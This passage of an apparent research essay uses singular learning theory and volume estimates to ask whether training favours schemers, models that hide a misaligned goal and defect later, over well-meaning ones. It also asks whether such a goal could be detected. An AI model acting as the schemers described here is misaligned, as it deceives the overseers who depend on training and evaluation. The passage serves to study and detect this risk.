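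Carlsmith's upper estimate for a pointer is that the intended goal takes 50 more parameters than the schemer's, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. Suppose that each extra parameter adds 1/2 to λ and that the rest of the network is equally free to vary under both goals. Then Δλ is 25. If the developers train on 10^13 tokens (words or word fragments), log n is about 29.9, and the log-odds shift by 25 × 29.9, or about 748 nats. Each nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so 748 nats multiply the odds against the model with the intended goal by about 10^325.

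One extra parameter is enough to matter, because it adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient and so changes the odds by a factor of √n, which is about 3.2 million for n = 10^13. To keep the odds within a factor of 10, the difference in learning coefficient, Δλ, would have to be below 0.08.

The same arithmetic can favour either kind of model. If a schemer's reasoning about training needs 51 precisely set parameters that the well-meaning model does not need, the schemer's coefficient is higher by 1/2, and the odds favour the well-meaning model by 3.2 million to one. Because premise 3 fails for a Bayesian learner, we would need to know the sign of Δλ to tell which kind of model is more likely, and nobody has established it. This failure is therefore not in itself an argument for expecting schemers.

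### Why 50 parameters cost more than 50 bits

Carlsmith arrived at 50 parameters by allowing one for each bit of a 50-bit label. If we count bits instead of parameters, the right label is one of 2^50 possible labels, which shifts the odds by a factor of about 10^15, or 35 nats. The free energy formula gives a factor 310 orders of magnitude larger for the same pointer.

The gap comes from how precisely the data determine each weight. When the loss rises quadratically as a weight moves away from its best value, n examples are enough to detect an error of roughly 1/√n in that weight. With 10^13 tokens, this is about three parts in ten million, and specifying a weight that precisely takes about 21.6 bits. Fifty such weights take about 1,080 bits.

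Urdshals and colleagues derive the same quantity from data compression. In their scheme, a sender transmits a model, rounded to some tolerance, and then the data in a code based on that model. A finer tolerance shortens the code for the data but lengthens the description of the model. The best tolerance is again proportional to 1/n, so the length of the model's description is λ log n, plus smaller terms.

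The right figure depends on how the network stores its pointer. Fifty weights that only need the right sign take 50 bits to specify, however much data there is, while 50 finely tuned weights take 1,080. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured for memorised data, 50 weights would take 180 bits, or a factor of 10^54. Even the lowest factor, 10^15 for 50 bits, would be decisive for an ideal Bayesian learner.

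### Constants and limited data

Watanabe's formula describes a fixed network as the amount of data grows without limit. The part it leaves out stays bounded as n grows, but it can still be enormous, because it can grow with the number of parameters. Levine writes it out for the classical case, where every parameter matters and the loss is quadratic near its minimum. The posterior weight then contains the factor

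(2π/n)^(d/2) · det(I)^(−1/2)

where I is the Fisher information matrix, which records how steeply the loss rises in every direction. The power of n is the familiar n^(−λ), with λ equal to d/2. The determinant is part of the constant c, and it multiplies together the steepness of all d directions.

In a network with a trillion such directions, a very slight difference in steepness can change the volume a lot. If the directions around one solution are flatter by 1.5 parts in a billion on geometric average, that solution's log volume rises by about 750 nats, as much as the effect of the 50-parameter pointer. The constants still matter at this amount of data, since 10^13 tokens is only ten per parameter.

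This is a good reason to distrust 10^325, but it doesn't support premise 3. The constants cancel only where the two solutions have the same geometry. Where the geometries differ, the constants could shift the odds in either direction by far more than 748 nats, and the difference in volume would then be larger than Δλ suggests. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the volume itself over a wide range of tolerances, rather than relying on the exponent alone.

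A better defence of the premise starts from the fact that a parameter costs the full ½ log n only if the data pin it down. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a version of the learning coefficient for limited data. When the loss is quadratic, each direction contributes

½ · s/(1 + s), with s = n · r² · μ

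Here μ is the curvature of the loss in that direction, and r is how far a weight can move under the prior, as a multiple of its typical size. In their formula, the setting that controls how strongly sampling favours low loss takes the place of n. If s is large, the direction contributes nearly 1/2, as in the asymptotic theory. If s is 1, it contributes 1/4, and if s is very small, it contributes almost nothing. Adding up these contributions as the data accumulate gives a total of ½ log(1 + s) nats for each direction.

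For a goal, s could be much smaller than 10^13, because the goal may only rarely affect the best next word. If it matters for one token in a million, the average curvature μ is a million times smaller than if it mattered for every token. Developers also do much of the shaping of a model's goals after pretraining, with far fewer examples. The weights may hardly move then, since rounding erases many of reinforcement learning's changes.

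The table applies these possibilities to 50 extra parameters. A curvature of 1 means that moving a weight by its typical size raises the loss by half a nat per example, which is a lot for one weight.

| Case | Nats per parameter | Total nats | Factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 tokens, μ = 1, r = 1 | 15.0 | 748 | 10^325 |
| 10^13 tokens, but the goal matters for one in a million | 8.1 | 403 | 10^175 |
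| 100,000 examples, μ = 1, r = 1 | 5.8 | 288 | 10^125 |
| One bit for each parameter | 0.69 | 35 | 10^15 |
| 100,000 examples, μ = 1, weights move by a thousandth of their size | 0.048 | 2.4 | 11 |

With less data, the factor is smaller but still huge, except in the last row, where it comes close to negligible. There the prior already confines the weights so tightly that the data constrain them little further, and the choice between goals depends mainly on which one the pretrained weights were closest to. A small coefficient difference hardly matters in this case because the weights barely move, regardless of the pointer's share of the network.

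### Many goals, and goals with unequal losses

Comparing one schemer with one well-meaning model ignores how many goals there are of each kind. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) explains that when parameter space is divided into regions that don't overlap, the total posterior weight is the sum of the regions' weights. Each weight is the exponential of minus the region's free energy, so the region with the lowest free energy usually dominates the sum.

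M goals of equal weight therefore add log M to the log-odds. If all of Carlsmith's 2^50 concepts could serve as goals for a schemer, they would add at most 35 nats, which is small beside 748 nats but equal to the penalty for a 50-bit label. So if the penalty for a pointer is one bit per parameter, the number of schemer goals matters as much as their simplicity. If it is 22 bits per parameter, the simplest goals dominate, because every extra parameter makes a goal 3.2 million times less likely.

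A small difference in loss can outweigh the difference in volume. Over 10^13 tokens, an advantage of 7.5 × 10^(−11) nats per token cancels 748 nats.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare a simple misaligned solution with a complex aligned one, and argue that selection by complexity matters for alignment even when the losses are unequal. In their example, developers specify the behaviour they want in a constitution and thousands of pages of detail, and a network uses a simpler shortcut that satisfies most of it. They regard the theory as a proof of concept that training could find such a solution and perhaps stay there. They also expect methods that shrink models to fit on phones or robots to worsen the problem, because these methods give up some performance to reduce complexity.

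Their log-odds contain the same term, Δλ · log n, so a small share isn't reassuring in their argument either. But in their case more data eventually favours the intended behaviour, because the shortcut has a higher loss. If a schemer does just as well in training as the intended model, more data would only further favour whichever of the two has the lower coefficient.

### Whether gradient descent samples by volume

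Every figure so far assumes a learner that samples from the Bayesian posterior. Under the volume hypothesis, real training is similar in that, apart from the loss, the kind of network it produces depends mainly on how much of parameter space each kind fills. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strong version from a weaker one about basins.

In the strong version, training samples from the posterior itself. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. It would be true in principle if training added the right kind of random noise at every step, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary training also produces a distribution with the wrong shape at small scales. In their toy model, networks start at random points around the bottom of a quadratic bowl and move downhill. Their spread in a direction of curvature h shrinks as e^(−ht), where t is the training time.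 For two directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the posterior is 10 times narrower in the steeper one. In the toy model, the spread in that direction is about 20,000 times narrower after 10 units of training time. Noise of equal strength in all directions would correct this, but the noise in SGD is stronger in steep directions.

The basin version compares whole basins, regardless of how training distributes networks within them. A basin is the region from which training leads to a particular set of low-loss solutions. According to this version, the chance of ending up in a basin is proportional to the probability that the initial random weights fall inside it.

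The two versions have very different consequences for goals. Under the strong version, a finely tuned pointer carries a penalty of 22 bits per parameter, because random sampling has to hit each value to within three parts in ten million. Gradient descent doesn't rely on chance in this way. If the slope of the loss leads each weight to the right value from almost any starting point, the basin can be large however small the target is. The remaining question is which concept the pointer settles on, and λ doesn't measure how much of the initial distribution leads to each one. So if the basin version is right, Δλ could be a poor guide to what training finds, even though volume does determine it.

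Most of the evidence concerns the strong version, because researchers can imitate a posterior by "guess and check", drawing random weights until they fit all the training examples. Early experiments by Chiang and colleagues found that such networks generalise about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that they generalise worse, and attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the networks and normalised the loss. Guess and check works only for tiny training sets. A function chosen at random fits n yes-or-no examples with probability 1/2^n, so Peleg and Hein's largest sets, of 32 examples, would take about 4 billion guesses.

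Pakman and colleagues reached 600 training examples by estimating the number of suitable settings in binary networks instead of guessing settings one by one. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical setting that fit them all scored 28.5% on new images, compared with 55.9% for SGD. With 600 images, the scores were 75.0% and 81.7%. The gap narrowed less for a wider network trained on pictures of clothing, where SGD was still 11.7 points ahead at 600 images.

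For goals, the gap that remains at 600 images seems to matter more than its narrowing. The number of settings falls off rapidly on either side of the typical accuracy, and the fall gets steeper with more data. SGD therefore regularly lands in regions that random choice would almost never hit, so something in the training process overrides large differences in volume. These networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights, and nobody knows whether the same is true of a large language model.

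*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the strong version can fail completely. It studies matrix factorisation, in which a simplified network has to reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements. As the network gets wider, guess and check ends up no better than drawing one random setting and ignoring the data, although gradient descent is known to generalise well. But as a linear network gets deeper instead, guess and check improves until it is perfect. Large language models are both wide and deep, so we can't tell from these theorems which effect would be stronger.

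There is less evidence about the basin version. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that generalise badly have smaller local volumes, but this would be expected under either version. They suggest testing the basin version more directly by estimating how much of the initial distribution leads to a given behaviour after training, but they did not do this.

### How finely training would have to follow volume

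Scherlis and Belrose also propose a way to measure how much volume matters without choosing between the two versions. They split the log-odds of a network ending in region A rather than region B into two terms. The first is the log of the ratio of the regions' volumes under the initial distribution. The second compares the average density of trained networks in each region, which measures how strongly training has concentrated networks there. This second term is zero before training starts, and their most modest hypothesis is that it remains smaller than the first even at the end of training.

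For a pointer worth 748 nats, this means that training must not favour one goal over the other by a factor of more than 10^325 for reasons unrelated to volume. Training could violate this condition, because it produces networks that would be far rarer than one in 10^325 if drawn at random. Scherlis and Belrose put the chance of drawing a trained language model of only 31 million parameters at random at about one in 10^360,000,000. The 325 orders of magnitude are less than a millionth of those 360 million. In a trillion-parameter network, where λ log n could be as high as 1.5 × 10^13 nats, 748 nats could be as little as one part in 20 billion.

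The size of the share matters only if training follows the logarithm of the volume approximately, with errors that grow in proportion to the total. A coefficient difference of 25 could then be smaller than the errors. But an error that affects both goals equally cancels, just as a shared world model does. Only errors that differ between the goals count, and two models that behave identically in training might have very few of those.

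Experiments on small networks suggest that training responds to differences in λ, though often late or weakly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime. Such a network often memorises its training examples first and finds the general rule only long after its training loss has fallen close to zero. Cullen and colleagues link this to a move from a solution with a higher λ to one with a lower λ. They stress that the theory ranks the solutions but doesn't predict when SGD will move between them, because the n in the formula is the number of examples, not the number of training steps. A model could therefore keep whichever goal it acquired first because training ended before the goal changed.

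*Patterning* comes closest to testing selection between solutions that do equally well. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to decide whether strings of parentheses are properly nested. They left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but was wrongly nested, so a network could get a perfect score by either checking the nesting or just counting. They then used the omitted strings to find out which method each network had learned. Most of the 100 networks counted and some checked the nesting, and average accuracy on these strings was 31%.

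Wang and Murfet then added training strings that both methods classify correctly but that should change the learning coefficients. When the added strings raised the coefficient of the nesting solution, all 100 retrained networks learned to count. A different set was meant to raise the coefficient of the counting solution. It lowered both coefficients instead, the nesting one by more, and the average accuracy rose to 50%. Both changes were in the direction the theory predicts. The added strings may also have affected training in ways unrelated to λ, so the experiment supports the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of λ.

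On the original data, some of the 100 networks learned one method and some learned the other. With 10,000 examples, a coefficient difference of 1 would give a Bayesian learner odds of 10,000 to one in favor of the simpler method, so nearly all the networks should have learned that one. Either the two coefficients happened to be almost equal, or SGD favors the simpler method much less strongly than the formula implies. If the preference is that weak for goals as well, a difference of 25 would make one kind of model more common without ruling out the other.

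## Measured volumes and learning coefficients of networks that behave differently

The values of Δλ so far have come from counting parameters. Researchers can also roughly estimate volumes and learning coefficients from trained networks. They have compared image classifiers that generalise well or badly, language models at successive points in training, agents that head for different places on a grid, and models that give bad advice only about medicine or about everything. None of these comparisons is between a schemer and a well-meaning model with equal training loss, so the results are only indirect evidence about goals.

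### How to estimate a local volume

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the local volume of a trained network, which is the probability that weights drawn from the initial distribution fall in the region around the trained weights where networks behave similarly. They compare behaviour using the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. A point belongs to the region if the average divergence stays below a limit, usually 0.01 nats, everywhere on the straight line from the trained weights to that point.

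The method has three steps:

1. Pick a random direction from the trained weights.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the average divergence reaches the limit.
3. Repeat this for 100 to 3,000 directions and average r^n, where n is the number of weights.

The volume is proportional to this average. (The initial distribution is usually a bell curve, so the full calculation also weights each stretch of the line by its probability.)

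The power n makes the average very hard to estimate. If n is a million, a direction that reaches 0.1% further than another contributes 10^434 times as much to the average. Nearly all the volume therefore lies along a few unusually long directions, which a sample of a few thousand directions will almost certainly miss.

Scherlis and Belrose calculate the volume estimate that a typical random direction gives when the region is an ellipsoid. The true volume depends on the geometric mean of the axes, but the distance to the boundary in a typical random direction depends on a harmonic mean, which is smaller. If an ellipsoid has a million axes, half of length 1 and half of length 100, the geometric mean is 10, but a typical random direction reaches a distance of only about 1.4. The estimated volume is too small by about 850,000 orders of magnitude.

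The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so the larger of two estimates is almost certainly the better one. Scherlis and Belrose obtained larger estimates by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They found these directions using the record of gradient sizes that Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps for each weight. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the estimate increased so much that taking more samples with the old method would probably not have matched it.

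Nobody knows how far the improved estimates still are from the truth. On a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, guiding the samples with the full matrix of curvatures barely helped, but using only its diagonal helped much more. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and could not fully explain it.

Their estimate of the local volume for Pythia 31M, one in 10^360,000,000, is about 39 bits per weight, compared with the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues measured for memorised data. The two figures measure different things, since the local volume also falls when training moves weights to values that are rare at initialisation. But we would also expect a tenfold gap if the estimated volume were much too small.

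As the limit ε was lowered, the measured volume for Pythia 31M shrank roughly as ε^(n/2), as if every weight mattered. This would imply a learning coefficient of about 15 million. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this is because they used KL divergence instead of the loss, or because the bell-shaped distribution cuts off flat directions. The sampling method may also contribute. If the divergence rises with the square of the distance along every sampled direction, r is proportional to √ε and r^n to ε^(n/2), no matter how many flat directions the sample missed.

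### A network trained to generalise badly

Scherlis and Belrose used the method to compare two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and the other with an added loss term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network still did well on its ordinary training images but generalised worse.

At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without the improved sampling. The difference also appeared when Scherlis and Belrose measured the divergence on ordinary training images. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to compare schemers with well-meaning models, because the two networks behave alike on those images. They hope such estimates will eventually help detect scheming.

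However, the poisoned network also had to learn to fail on a particular set of images, while a model with a different goal might not need any additional information. The comparison therefore shows that the method can detect a large difference in complexity, but it provides little evidence about whether the method could detect a difference of 50 parameters.

The poisoned network's volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training and fell below it only after about 30,000 steps, when the loss on ordinary new images and the loss on the separate set of images also diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose think the extra term at first just slowed learning, and a network that has learned less usually has a larger volume. Comparing two goals could mislead in the same way if one model had made more progress on its training task than the other.

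A single sample can also distort the result. When the researchers estimated the normal network's volume without the improved sampling, one exceptionally long direction accounted for almost all of the estimate.

### Learning coefficients of language models

LLC estimates avoid the average of r^n by using a sampler to find the average rise in loss near the trained weights, then multiplying it by a constant. In theory this constant is n/log n, where n is now the number of examples. Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable results with that value on the Pythia models, so they used 30. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, one estimate took about three and a half hours on a single high-end processor.

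They compared these estimates with how far each model could be compressed. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5, then recorded the number of values left. Over a large part of training, and with some checkpoints left out, a straight line fitted the relationship between this number and the estimated LLC with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. The relationship was looser when they instead compressed the models by replacing large matrices with products of smaller ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the amount of compression possible levelled off late in training while the LLC kept rising.

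The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks because both quantities rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues note that the compression results look similar when plotted against training steps. The LLC estimates clearly track one model's growing complexity, but this doesn't establish that they can rank two equally trained models with different goals. The researchers use the estimates only to compare checkpoints of one model under fixed settings.

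They also warn that the absolute values are unrealistic. The estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. By their theory, storing a model to within a loss tolerance ε takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. With λ at 500 and ε at 0.001, an entire language model would take about 5,000 bits, or roughly 600 bytes.

The choice of 30 explains much of this. At that setting, an estimate of 300 means the loss rises by 10 nats on average. A model that guesses at random among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 11 nats, so the typical perturbed network is already no better than random guessing. An estimate of a million would require an average rise of more than 33,000 nats. The estimator therefore can't give a realistic value for a large model at this setting.

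Both studies include Pythia 31M, but the two methods give learning coefficients for it that differ by a factor of at least 10,000. The way its local volume changes with the limit implies a coefficient of about 15 million, while the sampler gives an estimate in the hundreds. Some difference is expected, because Bushnaq and colleagues showed that a coefficient based on behaviour is never smaller than one based on the loss. But the estimation errors are too large to say how much of the gap is real.

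### Agents that head for different places

Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC for agents that pursue different targets. A 15-layer network steers a mouse around an open 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earns a larger reward the sooner it reaches a piece of cheese. In 40% of training episodes the cheese is in the top left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere.

With these settings, training usually passes through three stages, separated by sudden improvements. The table gives the average estimates over 25 training runs.

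| What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Goes to the top left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The coefficient rises by about 202 when the mouse's destination changes from the corner to the cheese, but not all of this should be attributed to the goal. The coefficient rises by 98 between the first two rows even though the mouse ends up in the corner in both, since moving up or left at random eventually takes it there. Seeking the cheese also requires an agent to perceive and compute different things than seeking the corner does, because it must use the cheese's position on every move, which a corner-seeking agent can mostly ignore.

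The agent that goes to the cheese also earns more reward, which favors it in training despite its higher coefficient. The two policies would earn the same reward only if the cheese were in the corner in every training episode. Elliott and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained that way kept going to the corner after the cheese had moved.

That result fits a preference for simpler policies, but the coefficients in the table can't confirm it, because they come from training in which the cheese was often outside the corner. If the cheese were always in the corner, the weights that locate it in other places would have no effect on the reward and could vary freely. The cheese-seeking agent would then have a different, probably lower, coefficient.

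The estimate can also change while behaviour stays the same. Late in training, the LLC of the cheese-seeking agents gradually fell although their policies hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the agents developing simpler representations of the same policy. Two agents with the same goal could therefore have different coefficients just because one had trained longer.

### Narrow and general misalignment

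Emergent misalignment allows a comparison that bears more directly on a model's character. When researchers trained a language model on 6,000 pieces of bad medical advice, it also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. They had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects to get one that was misaligned only about medicine. That model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

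The researchers made three pairs of narrow and general solutions. One pair used a vector added to the model's activations, and the other two used adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. Each solution changed only one layer, halfway through the model. The researchers compared the solutions in three ways.

- **Loss at a given size.** They scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss with smaller numbers.
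- **Robustness to noise.** They replaced part of each solution with random numbers, keeping its overall size the same. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every level of noise.
- **Reversion.** They removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution. The model became generally misaligned again.

The first two tests are related to volume. If an adapter's numbers are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, a solution with small numbers lies where the probability is higher. The noise test resembles the search for r in the local volume method, because a solution that tolerates more noise extends further in a typical direction. Both have the same weakness. Random noise has some component in every steep direction, so the rise in loss gives little information about the flat directions, which can account for most of the volume.

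Reversion is weaker evidence about volume. It shows that the loss decreases from the narrow solution to the general one once the penalty is removed, which could happen whichever region was larger.

More importantly, the general solution had a lower loss on the medical data, even when each solution was scaled to its best size. One proposed explanation is that a narrow model has to recognize whether a question is about medicine. When it fails to recognize a medical question, it gives a very low probability to the bad advice in the training data, which greatly increases the loss. A few such failures could add more to the loss than many slightly inaccurate predictions. Training might therefore favor the general solution because it is more accurate, simpler, or both, and these tests can't separate the two reasons.

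The analogy with scheming is also loose. A narrowly misaligned model has to recognise medical questions throughout training, so failing to recognise them correctly raises the loss, whereas a schemer's test for when to defect affects the training loss only if it wrongly triggers defection during training. The difficulty of learning narrow misalignment therefore doesn't imply that a schemer would be equally hard to learn.

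### Blocks, single directions and optimisers

Estimates for a whole network may be too coarse to detect a goal that occupies a small part of it. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) tested whether the sampler could measure smaller parts of a small transformer that had learned modular addition. The estimate was 116.7 ± 2.2 for the whole network and 147 ± 2 when only the weights of one block of neurons could vary. When only the weights of a single neuron that the network had stopped using could vary, the estimates were negative and did not stabilize at any setting.

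The restricted coefficient of a block can be estimated repeatably, but it can't be a share of the whole network's coefficient, because it came out larger. A single neuron was too small for the sampler, and a pointer of 50 parameters might not be much larger than that.

Shirodkar offers another method for single directions. In a dead direction, the loss rises more slowly than the square of the distance moved. For example, if a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights all start at zero and grow together by an amount t, the neuron's effect on the output grows as t^k and the loss as t^(2k). This direction's own coefficient is then 1/(2k), compared with 1/2 for an ordinary weight. For neurons that square their positive inputs, k is 3 and the coefficient is 1/6.

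The method finds k by moving along the direction and measuring how quickly the output becomes sensitive to further movement. It takes about 18 seconds on the small transformer and recovered the right value of k in networks where the answer was already known. But something else has to identify the direction first, since a random direction almost always looks ordinary. Shirodkar says that language models in standard pretraining have not yet formed dead directions of this kind. A researcher could measure a pointer this way only if they already knew where it was and that it was dead.

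The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, greatly affects the coefficients of individual blocks. Shirodkar trained the same one-block transformer on addition modulo 113 with each of seven optimisers, and all the networks scored between 98% and 100% on new problems. The table gives the median estimates from three runs for four of the optimisers.

| Optimiser | Coefficient of the neuron block | Coefficient of the attention block |
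|---|---|---|
| SGD | 756 | 624 |
| AdamW | 23 | 352 |
| Muon | 17 | 175 |
| A modified version of Adam | 0.4 | 230 |

Training with the modified Adam had shut off the input to the neuron block, so the block's weights no longer affected anything. Even excluding that case, the neuron block's coefficient differed by a factor of 44 among networks that did the same task almost equally well. The whole network's coefficient was nearly the same for all seven optimisers. An estimate for the part of a network that holds a goal could therefore depend more on the optimiser than on the goal.

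### How large the errors are

Shirodkar also reports two estimates of the coefficient for the same networks. One comes from the sampler, and the other is half the number of units counted (16,384) minus a third for each dead unit. For seven small transformers, the sampler's estimates ranged from 42 to 151 and the count-based estimates from 7,952 to 8,186. The two methods ranked the networks in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but their values differed by a factor of more than 50. The seven transformers came from a set of 18 checkpoints, and the sampler gave no usable estimate for another seven of the 18.

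*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) traced some of the error to its causes. One test added a little random noise to each measurement of the loss w², whose learning coefficient is exactly 1/2. A simple estimator returned 11.0 because it used the lowest measured loss as its reference point, and the noise made that value about 0.001 too low. The estimator multiplied this error by 10,000, which added about 10 to the result.

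Cai's own method uses the variance of the loss during sampling, which doesn't need a reference point. Measurement noise also inflates the variance, so the method measures the loss several times at the same weights and subtracts the part due to noise. On the same test, it returned 0.58, close to the 0.55 that a perfect measurement would give with that sampler.

The true learning coefficients of real networks aren't known, so estimates can't be checked against them. Cai applied five versions of the estimator to the same small classifiers of handwritten digits.

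| Version of the estimator | After 40 passes through the data | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, compared with the trained network | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss, compared with the lowest loss found | 117 | 91 |
| Average loss, compared with the end of training | 503 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected for noise | 180 | 228 |

Two versions rise between the two points and three fall, so even whether the networks appear to have become more complex depends on the version used. Cai warns that the versions aren't interchangeable, because they measure different quantities when sampling at a realistic distance from the trained weights. In the theoretical limit, under suitable conditions, the average and the variance give the same coefficient, so the disagreement suggests that these measurements are far from that limit. Noise also accounted for 77.5% of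 the uncorrected variance after 40 passes.

### Whether a goal would be visible

If the rest of a network is equally free to vary under both goals, a pointer of 50 parameters produces a Δλ of at most 25, and a concept of a million parameters produces at most 500,000. The effect on local volume depends on the limit for the divergence. At a limit of 0.01, each finely tuned parameter multiplies the volume by roughly √0.01, or one tenth, so the pointer reduces the volume by about 50 orders of magnitude and the concept reduces it by about a million.

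| Measurement | Variation or error | Effect of 50 parameters | Effect of a million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local volume (Scherlis and Belrose) | Thousands to millions of orders of magnitude between samples | 50 orders of magnitude | 1 million orders of magnitude |
| LLC of Pythia models (Urdshals and colleagues) | Estimates in the hundreds, true values unknown | 25 | 500,000 |
| LLC of cheese-seeking agents (Elliott and colleagues) | Standard deviation of 85 between runs | 25 | 500,000 |
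| LLC of a small transformer (Shirodkar) | 2.2 within one estimate | 25 | 500,000 |
| LLC of digit classifiers (Cai) | From 91 to 559 between versions of the estimator | 25 | 500,000 |

Random error alone would not make a difference of 25 undetectable in small networks. For the small transformer, 25 is more than ten times the error of the estimate. The agents vary more, but if the standard deviation were 85 for each of two goals, about 93 training runs per goal would make a difference of 25 equal to two standard errors.

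Systematic error is the harder problem, since changing the estimator can move the result by hundreds. Some of this error would cancel if researchers trained two copies of one pretrained network towards different goals with the same optimiser, then measured both with the same sampler settings. All of it would cancel only if it did not depend on the goal. Researchers might be able to measure a difference of 25 between two small networks this way, but they would first need to check the method on pairs whose true difference they knew.

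For large language models, current LLC estimates could miss even the bigger effect. With the multiplier of 30 that Urdshals and colleagues used, an LLC difference of 25 corresponds to a difference of 0.83 nats in average loss, which would be easy to see if the estimates were accurate. An LLC difference of 500,000 would require a difference of almost 17,000 nats, far outside the range the sampler can produce.

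The precision needed to compare local volumes can be expressed in terms of the distance r. In a model the size of Pythia 31M, a difference in volume of a million orders of magnitude corresponds to a change of about 8% in the typical distance, which might be detectable if most of the error were common to both networks. A difference of fifty orders of magnitude corresponds to a change of about four parts in a million. In a trillion-parameter model, r would have to be measured to about two parts in a million to detect the concept and one part in 10 billion to detect the pointer. The concept is easier to detect, but a schemer and an honest model both need it, so the difference between them is more likely to be the size of the pointer.
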